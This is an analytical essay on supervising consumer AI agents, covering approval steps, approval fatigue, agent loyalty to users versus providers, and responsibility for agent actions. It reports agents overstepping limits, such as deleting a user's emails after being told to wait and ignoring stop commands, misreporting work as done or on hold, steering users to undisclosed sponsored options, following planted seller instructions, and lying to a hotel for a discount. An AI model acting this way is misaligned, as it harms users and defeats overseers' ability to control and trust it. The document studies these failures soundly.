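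The value of *d* depends on what the screen shows. A user might catch 80% of bookings with the wrong dates but almost none with a hidden cancellation policy. In the second case *d* is close to zero, so the step saves almost nothing, even when the loss is large.

Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving reflexively, and the next section examines the evidence. If they are right, asking about trivial acts also lowers *d* for important ones, an effect that *c* leaves out. An agent that asks before it archives each newsletter could make its user more likely to approve the wrong hotel.

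The provider usually decides when the agent asks for approval, and its interests differ from the user's. Frequent interruptions may drive customers away, while an unwanted booking costs the provider little if the user has to pay for it. Google, for instance, tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases. A provider therefore has some reason to ask less often than users would want. It could also have a reason to ask too often, if each recorded approval makes it easier to blame the user later.

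### Why irreversible acts need approval most

The rule also shows why reversibility matters. If the hotel offers free cancellation and the user would notice and cancel 95% of unwanted bookings in time, the average loss from an unwanted booking falls from $438 to $21.90, ignoring the few minutes it takes to cancel. Even if the user catches 80% of mistakes at the approval step, the step then saves only about $0.35 per booking, which is less than it costs. The agent could instead book the room and send a notice.

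Users can't get their money back after booking a non-refundable room, so the approval step is their last chance to avoid the loss. It is also their last chance to stop an email that tells a whole office about a medical appointment, although the *L* of that email is hard to express in dollars. Price alone is therefore a poor guide to when an agent should ask for approval, since a $600 room with free cancellation may need it less than a $200 non-refundable room.

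Whether a user can undo an agent's action depends on how soon they notice it, as well as on the service's terms. Free cancellation until Friday is little help to someone who doesn't read the agent's messages until Sunday. Google advises users not to schedule sensitive tasks for Spark, partly because nobody may be there to stop a mistake. A scheduled task can still need approval partway through, and waiting for it is also a risk, since the last cheap room may sell out overnight.

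Designers can avoid some of these dilemmas by making an agent's actions easier to reverse. An agent could hold an outgoing email for ten minutes. It could also reserve a refundable room in the evening and ask in the morning whether the user wants to exchange it for the cheaper, non-refundable one. A user who forgets to answer might pay $10 more, but they would not lose $438 because they were asleep.

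## How well people supervise agents in practice

An approval step protects users only if they catch the bad actions it shows them. The hotel calculation used assumed rates, with users catching either 80% or 5% of unwanted bookings. Researchers have begun to measure how people supervise agents, mostly by studying programmers, who were the first to use agents in large numbers.

### The deleted inbox

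In February 2026 an agent deleted messages from Summer Yue's inbox after she had told it to wait for her approval. Yue directs safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab, according to Krebs on Security (2026), so she presumably understood the risks better than most users. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and can read files, run commands and send messages.

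Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces Yue's own account on his weblog. She had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real one was far larger. Her screenshots show the agent running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. At 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", but the commands continued. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut it down there.

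Yue believes her instruction to wait disappeared during compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task reaches that limit, the agent's software compresses the earlier text to make room, as Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* explains.

Tests in *The Missing Boundary* (2026) show that an agent can violate a user's instructions when a compressed summary leaves them out. In one test, the user told an agent not to delete any messages and to wait for confirmation. The summary left out these instructions, and the agent deleted three messages. In another, the summary left out an order to cancel all work if the user stopped the task, and the agent published a software release after reporting that it was on hold. Two models behaved differently in a content-moderation test with the same incomplete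 summary, so the outcome also depends on the model.

Yue knew what the agent was doing, understood it and objected within minutes. She could not change the outcome from her phone because her instruction and later messages were all text, which the model could lose or disregard. If her email service had let the agent read messages but not delete them, that limit would have survived compaction.

She also trusted the agent because it had succeeded on a small inbox, but that test apparently never triggered compaction, so it could not have revealed the problem. Users of consumer agents may easily make the same mistake by trusting an agent after a small task and then giving it one that differs in ways they can't see.

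When Yue later confronted the agent, it acknowledged breaking her instruction and said it wouldn't happen again, according to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. That assurance was unreliable because the next compaction could remove it too.

### Delegation regret

Yue had told her agent to wait, but people may also want an agent to check with them after they have told it to go ahead. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, with invented documents and a test email account. The students rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

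| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 raised this as a concern. Most still thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction *delegation regret*, in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking. It also appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder.

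One student admitted having told the agent to send the email, but still expected a chance to review it and perhaps edit it. The student had expressly authorized the agent to send an email, but had not approved this particular one, which did not exist yet. The Lisbon user is in a similar position, because telling an agent to book a room is different from approving the room it finds.

Pochampally and colleagues suggest that the students reacted strongly because the email was irreversible and another person would see it. They contrast the email with the submission check, which had higher stakes but caused little concern. The comparison is imperfect, because in the submission task the agent only identified a file, and the student could still check it before handing anything in. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the unease may have been about its quality. The researchers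 acknowledge that their design can't separate these causes.

The students clearly wanted to see the email before it went out. The study can't show how carefully they would read their hundredth preview.

### What users report going wrong

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) catalogued a much wider range of complaints. The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and excluded cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task. They developed categories by reading posts, with a language model suggesting additions, and then used the model to sort the whole collection.

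The researchers found 4,367 posts that described at least one failure. They sorted the 6,623 separate instances in these posts into 23 categories in seven groups, and called the result MANDATE.

| Group | Share of reported failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | 29.0% | Running on without making progress (15.4%) |
| Following instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignoring an explicit instruction (13.0%); departing from an agreed plan (11.5%) |
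| Misreporting | 17.3% | Reporting actions it never took (10.3%) |
| Limits of autonomy | 15.7% | Acting outside the task (7.5%); taking a consequential step without asking (4.2%) |
| Manner towards the user | 6.8% | Sounding more certain than it should (3.6%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Revealing the names of a business's customers |
| Meeting a target but missing its purpose | 1.9% | Marking support tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed it |

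These percentages are shares of complaints, so the 7.5% does not measure how often agents go outside the task. People whose agents worked well had less reason to post, and people couldn't report failures they didn't notice. In a check against human readers, the language model's labels were about 95% accurate, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures the readers had identified.

Complaints about agents that acted without asking outnumbered complaints about needless questions by more than three to one. This is some evidence against the idea that users mainly want fewer interruptions, although few people would write a post about an annoyance as small as a needless question.

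False reports are a particular problem for oversight because users often rely on the agent's report to decide whether to look more closely. One user discovered that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. Similarly, an agent might tell a consumer that it has cancelled a subscription that is still charging their card.

The researchers then surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. Each participant read short scenarios for five of the 23 categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Participants generally judged the more severe failures harder to notice. The rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. On average, participants rated the severity of bypassing a security control at 4.24 out of 5, compared with 1.93 for asking unnecessarily.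 The failures they considered both severe and hard to notice included acting without asking and reporting actions never taken.

If these judgements are right, users will tend to notice an agent's flattery and miss a security control it has bypassed. But the survey recorded only what people expected to notice and didn't test whether they would. Unfamiliarity may also explain part of the correlation. Participants who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than those who merely thought it plausible, so rare failures could seem both severe and hard to notice partly because few raters had experienced them.

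Users also have trouble recalling agents' failures without a prompt. When the researchers asked participants to recall a failure they had experienced, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. Yet when participants later read the scenarios, they recognised the failure from experience in 187 of 365 cases. Thirteen of the 16 who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. Users who can't remember how an agent has failed will struggle to choose the right permissions for it.

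Participants who had experienced a failure most often suggested changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their suggestions. Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing the agent's permissions. New instructions are quick to write, but this kind of control did not work for Yue.

Mittal and colleagues also compared how often users experience each failure with how much researchers study it. They identified 214 influential papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar signs of an active field, but only 20 dealt with agents acting for a user. Eleven of 17 raters had experienced an agent running on without progress, a failure that has attracted little research. Exposure of information has an established research community, although only one of 14 raters had experienced it. The researchers don't conclude that exposure deserves less attention, since a single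 leak can do serious harm.

Most of this evidence comes from programmers and other technical users. Communities for coding tools were among the largest in the sample. The researchers looked for communities about writing, research and administrative work, but those they found had fewer than 100 members and were largely inactive. In the survey, 45% of participants worked in software engineering and 32% in research.

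### How often people approve, and what they catch

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it acted, for example before running a command on their computer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for a piece of work.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that users were careless, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. A better test is whether people catch the dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in an artificial environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command.

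Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In the earlier hotel example, a 5% catch rate was too low to justify asking. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

This is good evidence of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they have already approved so much. The exact percentages are less reliable because the testers' own files weren't at risk, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test could do real damage. The testers who answered 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

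Anthropic has an interest in the study's result. It published the study while announcing that an automatic check would replace most prompts, and it promotes the productivity gains from that change. Its *Running auto mode in production* reports that the change lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions.

The difference between plans and permission prompts may be more useful to designers of consumer agents. A plan gives the user something to decide before the work begins, and the user loses little by rejecting it. Users may reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch. But it does suggest that people pay more attention to a decision about the whole task than to a long series of routine requests.

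Many users remove approval steps themselves. In the same data, 62% had turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for commands that can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic staff told Willison that almost everyone there uses the automatic mode.

An automatic check isn't subject to fatigue, but it can't fully replace the user. Software can learn to recognise a command that wipes a company's database, because that is dangerous whoever the user is. A non-refundable room, however, may suit one traveller and be a mistake for another. If the user has never mentioned refunds, the check has little basis for stopping a non-refundable booking at $438. In October Anthropic announced that it would make the automatic mode the default in most Claude apps, although the published data cover only Claude Code.

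### Does using an agent make people worse at supervising it?

Using agents can cause approval fatigue, which might wear off after a night's sleep. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it also does longer-lasting damage to people's ability to supervise agents.

They argue that supervising an agent requires users to follow its plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee that step's consequences, while trying to get their own work done. Agents produce text faster than anyone can review it, so people fall back on shortcuts. They may mistake a fluent explanation for a correct one, or assume that the agent will do exactly what its plan describes.

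People who hand over a task get less practice at it, so they are less able to spot when an agent does it badly. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Later research documented *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues think agents bring the same problem to many more tasks and make people worse overseers.

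Training could make matters worse if a provider trains its agent using approval as a sign of success. Approvals from tired users would then reinforce whatever was easy to approve, and the agent might learn to write confident, oversimplified summaries that discourage careful reading. Mitchell and colleagues raise this feedback loop as a possibility but do not measure it.

Anthropic's testers became less vigilant within a session, but the evidence for lasting loss of skill is weaker and relies more on early studies and self-reports. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, a very different task from approving a hotel booking. Many consumer tasks also involve little skill to lose, since almost anyone can see that a booking has the wrong date. The worry is more plausible where people learn what is normal by doing the task.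 For example, after five years of letting an agent renew their car insurance, a user may no longer know what a reasonable premium is.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. This reply is good for a long task with many rapid steps, but weaker for a single purchase, such as a hotel room, which the user can evaluate much like a search result.

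The main evidence that people adapt their supervision as they gain experience comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code before the automatic mode became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

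Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users check each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which on this view makes their supervision better even though it is less frequent.

The data give much stronger evidence for less frequent supervision than for better supervision. Someone who stops approving steps in advance has more bad steps left to interrupt, so interruptions could rise without any improvement in judgement. People also interrupted for mixed reasons. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. The figures also leave out mistakes that nobody interrupted.

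*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of submissions in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Over the same span, their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell during the study period, so the reviewers were probably not becoming more lenient in general.

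Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have approved more code while still inspecting it as closely as before. But a reviewer with good reason to trust an agent might sensibly check less, and better code would need fewer comments. The researchers concede that they couldn't measure whether the code had improved, so their results don't show that reviewers were wrong to approve more and comment less.

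Researchers could compare new and experienced users directly by inserting known errors into an agent's work and counting how many each group catches. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors canaries and recommend them as a regular check on supervisors. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands was similar, but it covered only single sessions, so it can't show what happens over months of use.

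Several of their other remedies assume an employer who can rotate reviewers, enforce breaks or ask a second person to check an important decision. A consumer at home usually has to manage alone. One proposal that would suit consumers is to have people record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Before showing any rooms, the Lisbon agent could ask whether the user would give up a refund to save $10. The user would then have to think about refunds before any particular room looked attractive.

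### What coding data can show about consumers

Programmers and consumers supervise agents under different conditions. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. A consumer who gives an agent two tasks a week would take about seven years to reach 750 sessions. That person might avoid the worst approval fatigue but would be slow to develop whatever judgement comes with experience. A single task with dozens of approval requests could still cause fatigue.

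Consumers may find their approval requests easier to understand. A dangerous command can look much like a safe one, even to a programmer, but most people can read a price and a date. Consumers might therefore catch far more than 13.6% of bookings for the wrong week.

Programmers can also undo more, because they usually keep earlier versions of their code. A bad edit they approve is often easy to reverse, so some of their leniency is reasonable. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its developer platform were irreversible, but nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The share could be much higher for agents that send emails and spend money.

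Checking the result also differs between coding and booking travel. One programmer in the MANDATE survey had stopped trusting the agent's summaries and inspected every change to the code before accepting it. A traveller's hotel confirmation would show a wrong date, but not that the agent had passed over a refundable room that cost $10 more.

The coding data show that even skilled people approve dangerous actions when requests are frequent and look alike, but they don't show how often people would catch mistakes in hotel bookings. The Virginia Tech study involved more ordinary tasks, but it measured how students felt about an email the agent had already sent, not whether they would have caught a mistake in it.

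A provider could measure how well users catch an agent's mistakes by testing those who consent. Among good bookings, the agent would occasionally propose a room for the wrong week or one with an unwanted cancellation policy, and the provider would count how many users declined. If a user approved a faulty booking, the software would cancel it before any payment went through. If most users caught the wrong week but missed the policy, the provider would know that its approval screen worked for dates but not for refund terms. It would also know that a recorded approval proves little about what the user noticed, which matters when the provider later wants to blame the user.

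## Loyalty: whose interests the agent serves

An approval screen can show a room's price and cancellation terms but not why the agent chose that room. Suppose the hotel in Lisbon pays the agent's provider a 10% commission, or $43.80 on the $438 booking. A similar hotel on the next street has a refundable room for $448 but pays the provider nothing. The user sees only the first hotel and approves the booking.

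Loyalty means acting for the user's interests rather than those of the provider or a seller. The law of agency requires this of human agents. Someone who owes this duty when booking rooms for a client may not hide a conflict of interest or take a secret commission from a hotel. The client can traditionally claim the commission even if the room was good value, because the rule is meant to prevent temptation from influencing the agent's judgement.

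*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that loyalty requires more than helpfulness, which is mostly about following directions efficiently. The Lisbon agent was helpful because it followed its directions, but it was not loyal if it chose the hotel because of the commission.

*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for agents that bargain on a person's behalf, separates loyalty from other duties, such as confidentiality. An agent that reveals the user's $450 limit to the hotel breaches confidentiality, and the hotel may well raise its price to $449. The test defines loyalty narrowly, as never committing the user to terms worse than their limit, so an agent that booked a $438 room for a commission would pass.

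### Loyalty is not competence

The booking alone doesn't show whether the agent was loyal, because a loyal agent can choose badly by misreading the refundable room's price, and the hotel that pays a disloyal agent's commission may also suit the user. A better test is to move the commission to the other hotel and repeat the request. If the agent switches to that hotel, the commission influenced its choice.

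Software has no interests of its own, so "a loyal agent" here means one that its provider designed to make choices based only on the user's interests.

People can be steered without being noticeably worse off. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants. A chatbot that actively promoted randomly sponsored e-books got many more people to choose them than ordinary search placement did. But when participants could swap their book for $1, there was no significant drop in how much they valued the books. This choice is too coarse to rule out a small loss, and the loss on a hotel room could be much larger.

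### How an agent's choice can be bent

| Route | What happens in Lisbon | Who causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking deal | The agent favours hotels that pay its provider a commission | The provider and the hotel |
| Advertising | A hotel buys a prominent place in the agent's answer or on a site the agent searches | The hotel, with the provider or the site |
| The provider's own shop | The provider owns a booking site, and its agent looks there first | The provider |
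| Model bias | The model tends to pick whichever room comes first | Nobody intends it |
| Writing for agents | The hotel words its listing to appeal to the model | The hotel |

Model bias and seller wording are problems of competence, because the provider gains nothing from them. They can become problems of loyalty if the provider profits from them. For example, a provider that knows its model favours the first room on a list could sell that position.

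### Commissions and advertising

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models handle a conflict between the interests of the user and those of a company that earns commissions. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant. Its system prompt, standing instructions that users don't normally see, encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The model then recommended one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the other.

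Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that was not a sponsor. Every model sometimes suggested a sponsored alternative. When they did, GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%.

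A reader commenting on Leff's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* objected that agents told to prioritise sponsored flights had simply followed instructions. The objection is partly right, since the experiment doesn't show that any real provider gives such instructions. But the wide differences between models suggest that the instructions don't fully explain the results. The experiment also shows that a provider could steer agents towards sponsored flights with just a few sentences in the system prompt.

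*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tests on two older OpenAI models and ten models that anyone can download. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81% across models. In a harsher test, the user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 96% of trials.

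Maier and colleagues note that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026. An advertisement next to an answer need not affect the answer, but *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic study of advertising-funded chatbots, warns that a sponsored comparison may favour a product that suits the user less well. It adds that a more capable model can also match advertisements to users better, which makes its advertising more valuable. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines servers that deliver advertising to agents through the Model Context Protocol, in which case the user may never see the advertisement.

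### The provider's own shop

A shop that runs its own agent has a conflict of interest. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping compares products, fills the shopper's cart and makes routine purchases, according to *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026). A shopper might reasonably ask whether Alexa would recommend a cheaper lamp from another store.

The closest evidence that agents favour their own makers comes from programming. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that when Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents could choose freely between the two companies' software kits, Claude used Anthropic's more than 80% of the time and Codex used OpenAI's almost always. When told that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched, but Claude did not. The preference might come from training on the maker's documentation rather than from a decision to favour its products, but the maker gains sales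 in either case.

### What agents buy when nobody pays the provider

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop to measure what affects agents' choices. Each page showed eight listings taken from Amazon, in two rows of four. For each of eight product types, they created 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. This randomization let them separate the effect of each feature from the quality of the product.

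Their statistical model assigns each feature a number, β, and the feature multiplies a product's odds of being chosen by e^β. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, an "Overall Pick" label had a β of 1.897, which multiplies the odds by about 6.7. The label therefore raises a product's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 42.6% (odds of 6.7 to 9). The same label raises a 10% chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4 and to 19.9% with GPT-4.1.

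A "Sponsored" label lowered a product's 10% chance of being chosen to between 7.9% and 8.9%. But advertisers also pay for position, and all three models favoured the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving from the bottom row to the top multiplied a product's odds by 3.4, while the label multiplied them by 0.87. A product whose seller paid to move it from the bottom row to the top would therefore roughly triple its odds despite the label. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

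*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are also easy to steer. The researchers built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents 52 shopping tasks, each with about 70 products, exactly one of which was best for the user. Agents bought that product in 78.6% of runs on neutral sites, but in only 17.3% when the researchers turned on eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, fees disclosed late and claims of scarcity. The products and their full prices stayed the same.

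The strongest model in the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol on a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. On the general shopping site, sponsored placement alone cut its score from 100% to 63.3%. In a separate test, the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, agents looked at the product in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they bought it in 48 of 60. The placement changed how agents judged the product as well as whether they found it.

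With every technique turned on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the shopping site's small catalogue rose from 51.7% at the low reasoning setting to 90.0% at the high one. But it failed in all 50 runs on a catalogue of 2,112 products, each time stopping on the first of 88 pages of results. It succeeded in 90% of runs on the neutral version of that catalogue.

These scores exaggerate the harm to a typical shopper, because choosing the second-best product counts as a failure and the sales techniques never favoured the best one. The agents' mistakes are also partly fixable. When Li and colleagues made GPT-5.6 Sol identify the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying, its score on the large catalogue rose from zero to 80%. A provider that earns money from sponsored placement has less reason to add these steps, so mistakes caused by a lack of competence can persist because of a conflict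 of interest.

Agents can also favour whoever answers first. In the Microsoft study *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which agents for up to 100 customers looked for restaurants or contractors among up to 300 businesses, whose own agents replied with offers. The customers' agents accepted the first offer in 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

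When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses they found, so an agent that could check fifty hotels may check only three. Nobody was paying these agents to favour a business, and Bansal and colleagues attribute the losses to mistakes.

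### Sellers who write for agents

A hotel can influence an agent by changing its own listing, without paying anyone. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to agents, without inventing any features. On average, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points.

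Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measure the influence of such wording in money. They showed models two closely matched products, added a sales phrase to one, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines, they tested six kinds of wording. With each kind, models chose the product with the phrase at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset the phrase ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the same range applied to hotels, a room priced at $366 to $437, depending on the phrase, could compete evenly with a similar $360 room.

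Some of this influence may be reasonable. "Chosen by over 10,000 customers" is useful information if it is true. A preference for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" is harder to defend, because the two statements mean the same thing. That difference in wording produced one of the largest premiums in the study.

Sellers can also lie. In Magentic Marketplace, some businesses invented awards or planted false instructions for the customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but planted instructions often redirected every payment made by weaker models such as GPT-4o.

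### When a stronger agent bargains against a weaker one

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when people have agents of unequal ability. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received $100 to spend in a marketplace for their own belongings. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then negotiated in Slack without consulting them.

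The company ran four versions of the market. In two of them, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. Only one version was real. It used Opus on both sides and produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Compared with Haiku, Opus earned sellers an average of $2.68 more for the same item and saved buyers $2.45. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices.

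The people with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 was fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and Anthropic sells the stronger model, Opus, which is reason for some caution about the exact figures. Haiku was no less loyal than Opus, since neither stood to gain from the other side. But a commission that cost users a similar amount would probably be just as hard to notice.

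### What could keep agents loyal

One remedy is a legal duty of loyalty. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), the fiduciary duties that bind some human advisers do not extend to conversational AI. If they did, an agent with a conflict of interest would have to disclose it, remove it or decline to help.

Companies may object that they don't understand their models well enough to guarantee loyalty. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* replies that this would be a reason not to deploy the agents. That goes further than necessary, because a provider can refuse commissions, or keep the list of hotels that pay commissions away from its model, without fully understanding the model. The law regulates the payments human advisers may take because nobody can inspect their motives. A similar duty for providers would not remove the model's own biases.

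A more difficult objection is that a ban might exclude people who can't afford a subscription, since commissions and advertising can pay for agents that users get for free. Charging every hotel the same flat fee would reduce the conflict of interest, because the provider would earn nothing extra by favouring one paying hotel over another. But the provider would still have a reason to favour hotels that pay over those that don't.

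The duty of loyalty also needs limits beyond the law. *AI Agents and the Law* would require loyalty except where it breaks the law, but an agent could legally reserve three refundable rooms while its user decides between them, leaving fewer for other travellers.

Disclosure is less demanding than loyalty. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* argues that policymakers must ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when they work for a corporation. But a disclosure made to an agent may never reach the user. For example, an agent can read a booking site's "Sponsored" label on a hotel and leave it out of its summary. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment were told about the sponsorship in their instructions but usually failed to mention it.

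The provider should therefore use ordinary software to show the disclosure on the approval screen, so that it doesn't depend on the model's output. The Lisbon user who read "This hotel pays us $43.80" would know about the conflict, but not whether it changed the result. The screen would be more useful if it also showed the best room from a hotel that pays the provider nothing. Even then, tired users may approve without reading it.

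Independent auditors could move the commission between hotels over many requests and count how often the agent's choice changed. Allouah and colleagues propose public profiles that show how each agent responds to position, price and labels, because shopping has no single right answer for ranking agents.

Audit results can go out of date quickly. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Small errors in a test can also distort the result. In an early version of their replication, Maier and colleagues measured a sponsored rate of 4.7%, which was far too low, because the model grading the answers ran out of space before giving a verdict. Auditors would need to repeat their tests after every major update and publish their code. They would also need to test the finished product, including the provider's instructions and commission deals, because a test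 of the model alone would miss both.

Finally, users could choose their own agents and leave disloyal ones. This would put pressure on providers without requiring a regulator to define what makes a hotel room good. But an agent's memory of its user may be hard to transfer to another agent, and a shop can block outside agents in favour of its own. People also switch only if they notice a problem, and Project Deal suggests that they often won't. Competition therefore works better with audits that show users what they can't see.

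Users can also protect themselves to some extent. When Maier and colleagues added a short request for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the downloadable models and from 53.0% to zero in OpenAI's. However, those models had only two flights to compare and were given both. An agent searching for Lisbon hotels would choose which ones to list, so its table could omit the refundable room on the next street.

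## Moral responsibility for what an agent does

Suppose the user asks the agent to book the $438 room in Lisbon and to see whether the hotel will lower the price. The agent writes to the hotel that the user is coming to Lisbon for their father's funeral, and the manager takes $40 off. The user's father is alive. The user learns about the message at check-in, when the receptionist offers condolences.

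The message deceived the manager, but it is unclear who should be held responsible. The user asked for a discount but didn't ask the agent to lie, and nobody at the provider knew about the trip. The Ninth Circuit's view that the user is the one who accesses a website doesn't settle this, because it concerns access to a computer, not blame for what an agent writes. Asking what the agent intended doesn't help either. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that negotiate for two colleagues, defines deception by behaviour, without reference to intent.

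### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. He ties responsibility to control. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows that candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible instead.

His example of a learning machine is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building told it to do this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it because the lift had changed its own program since the sale.

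Applied to the message about the funeral, the argument runs as follows:

1. People are responsible for an act only if they could control and foresee it.
2. The user could not control or foresee the lie.
3. The provider could not control or foresee it either.
4. The agent is a machine, so it cannot be responsible.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible for the lie.

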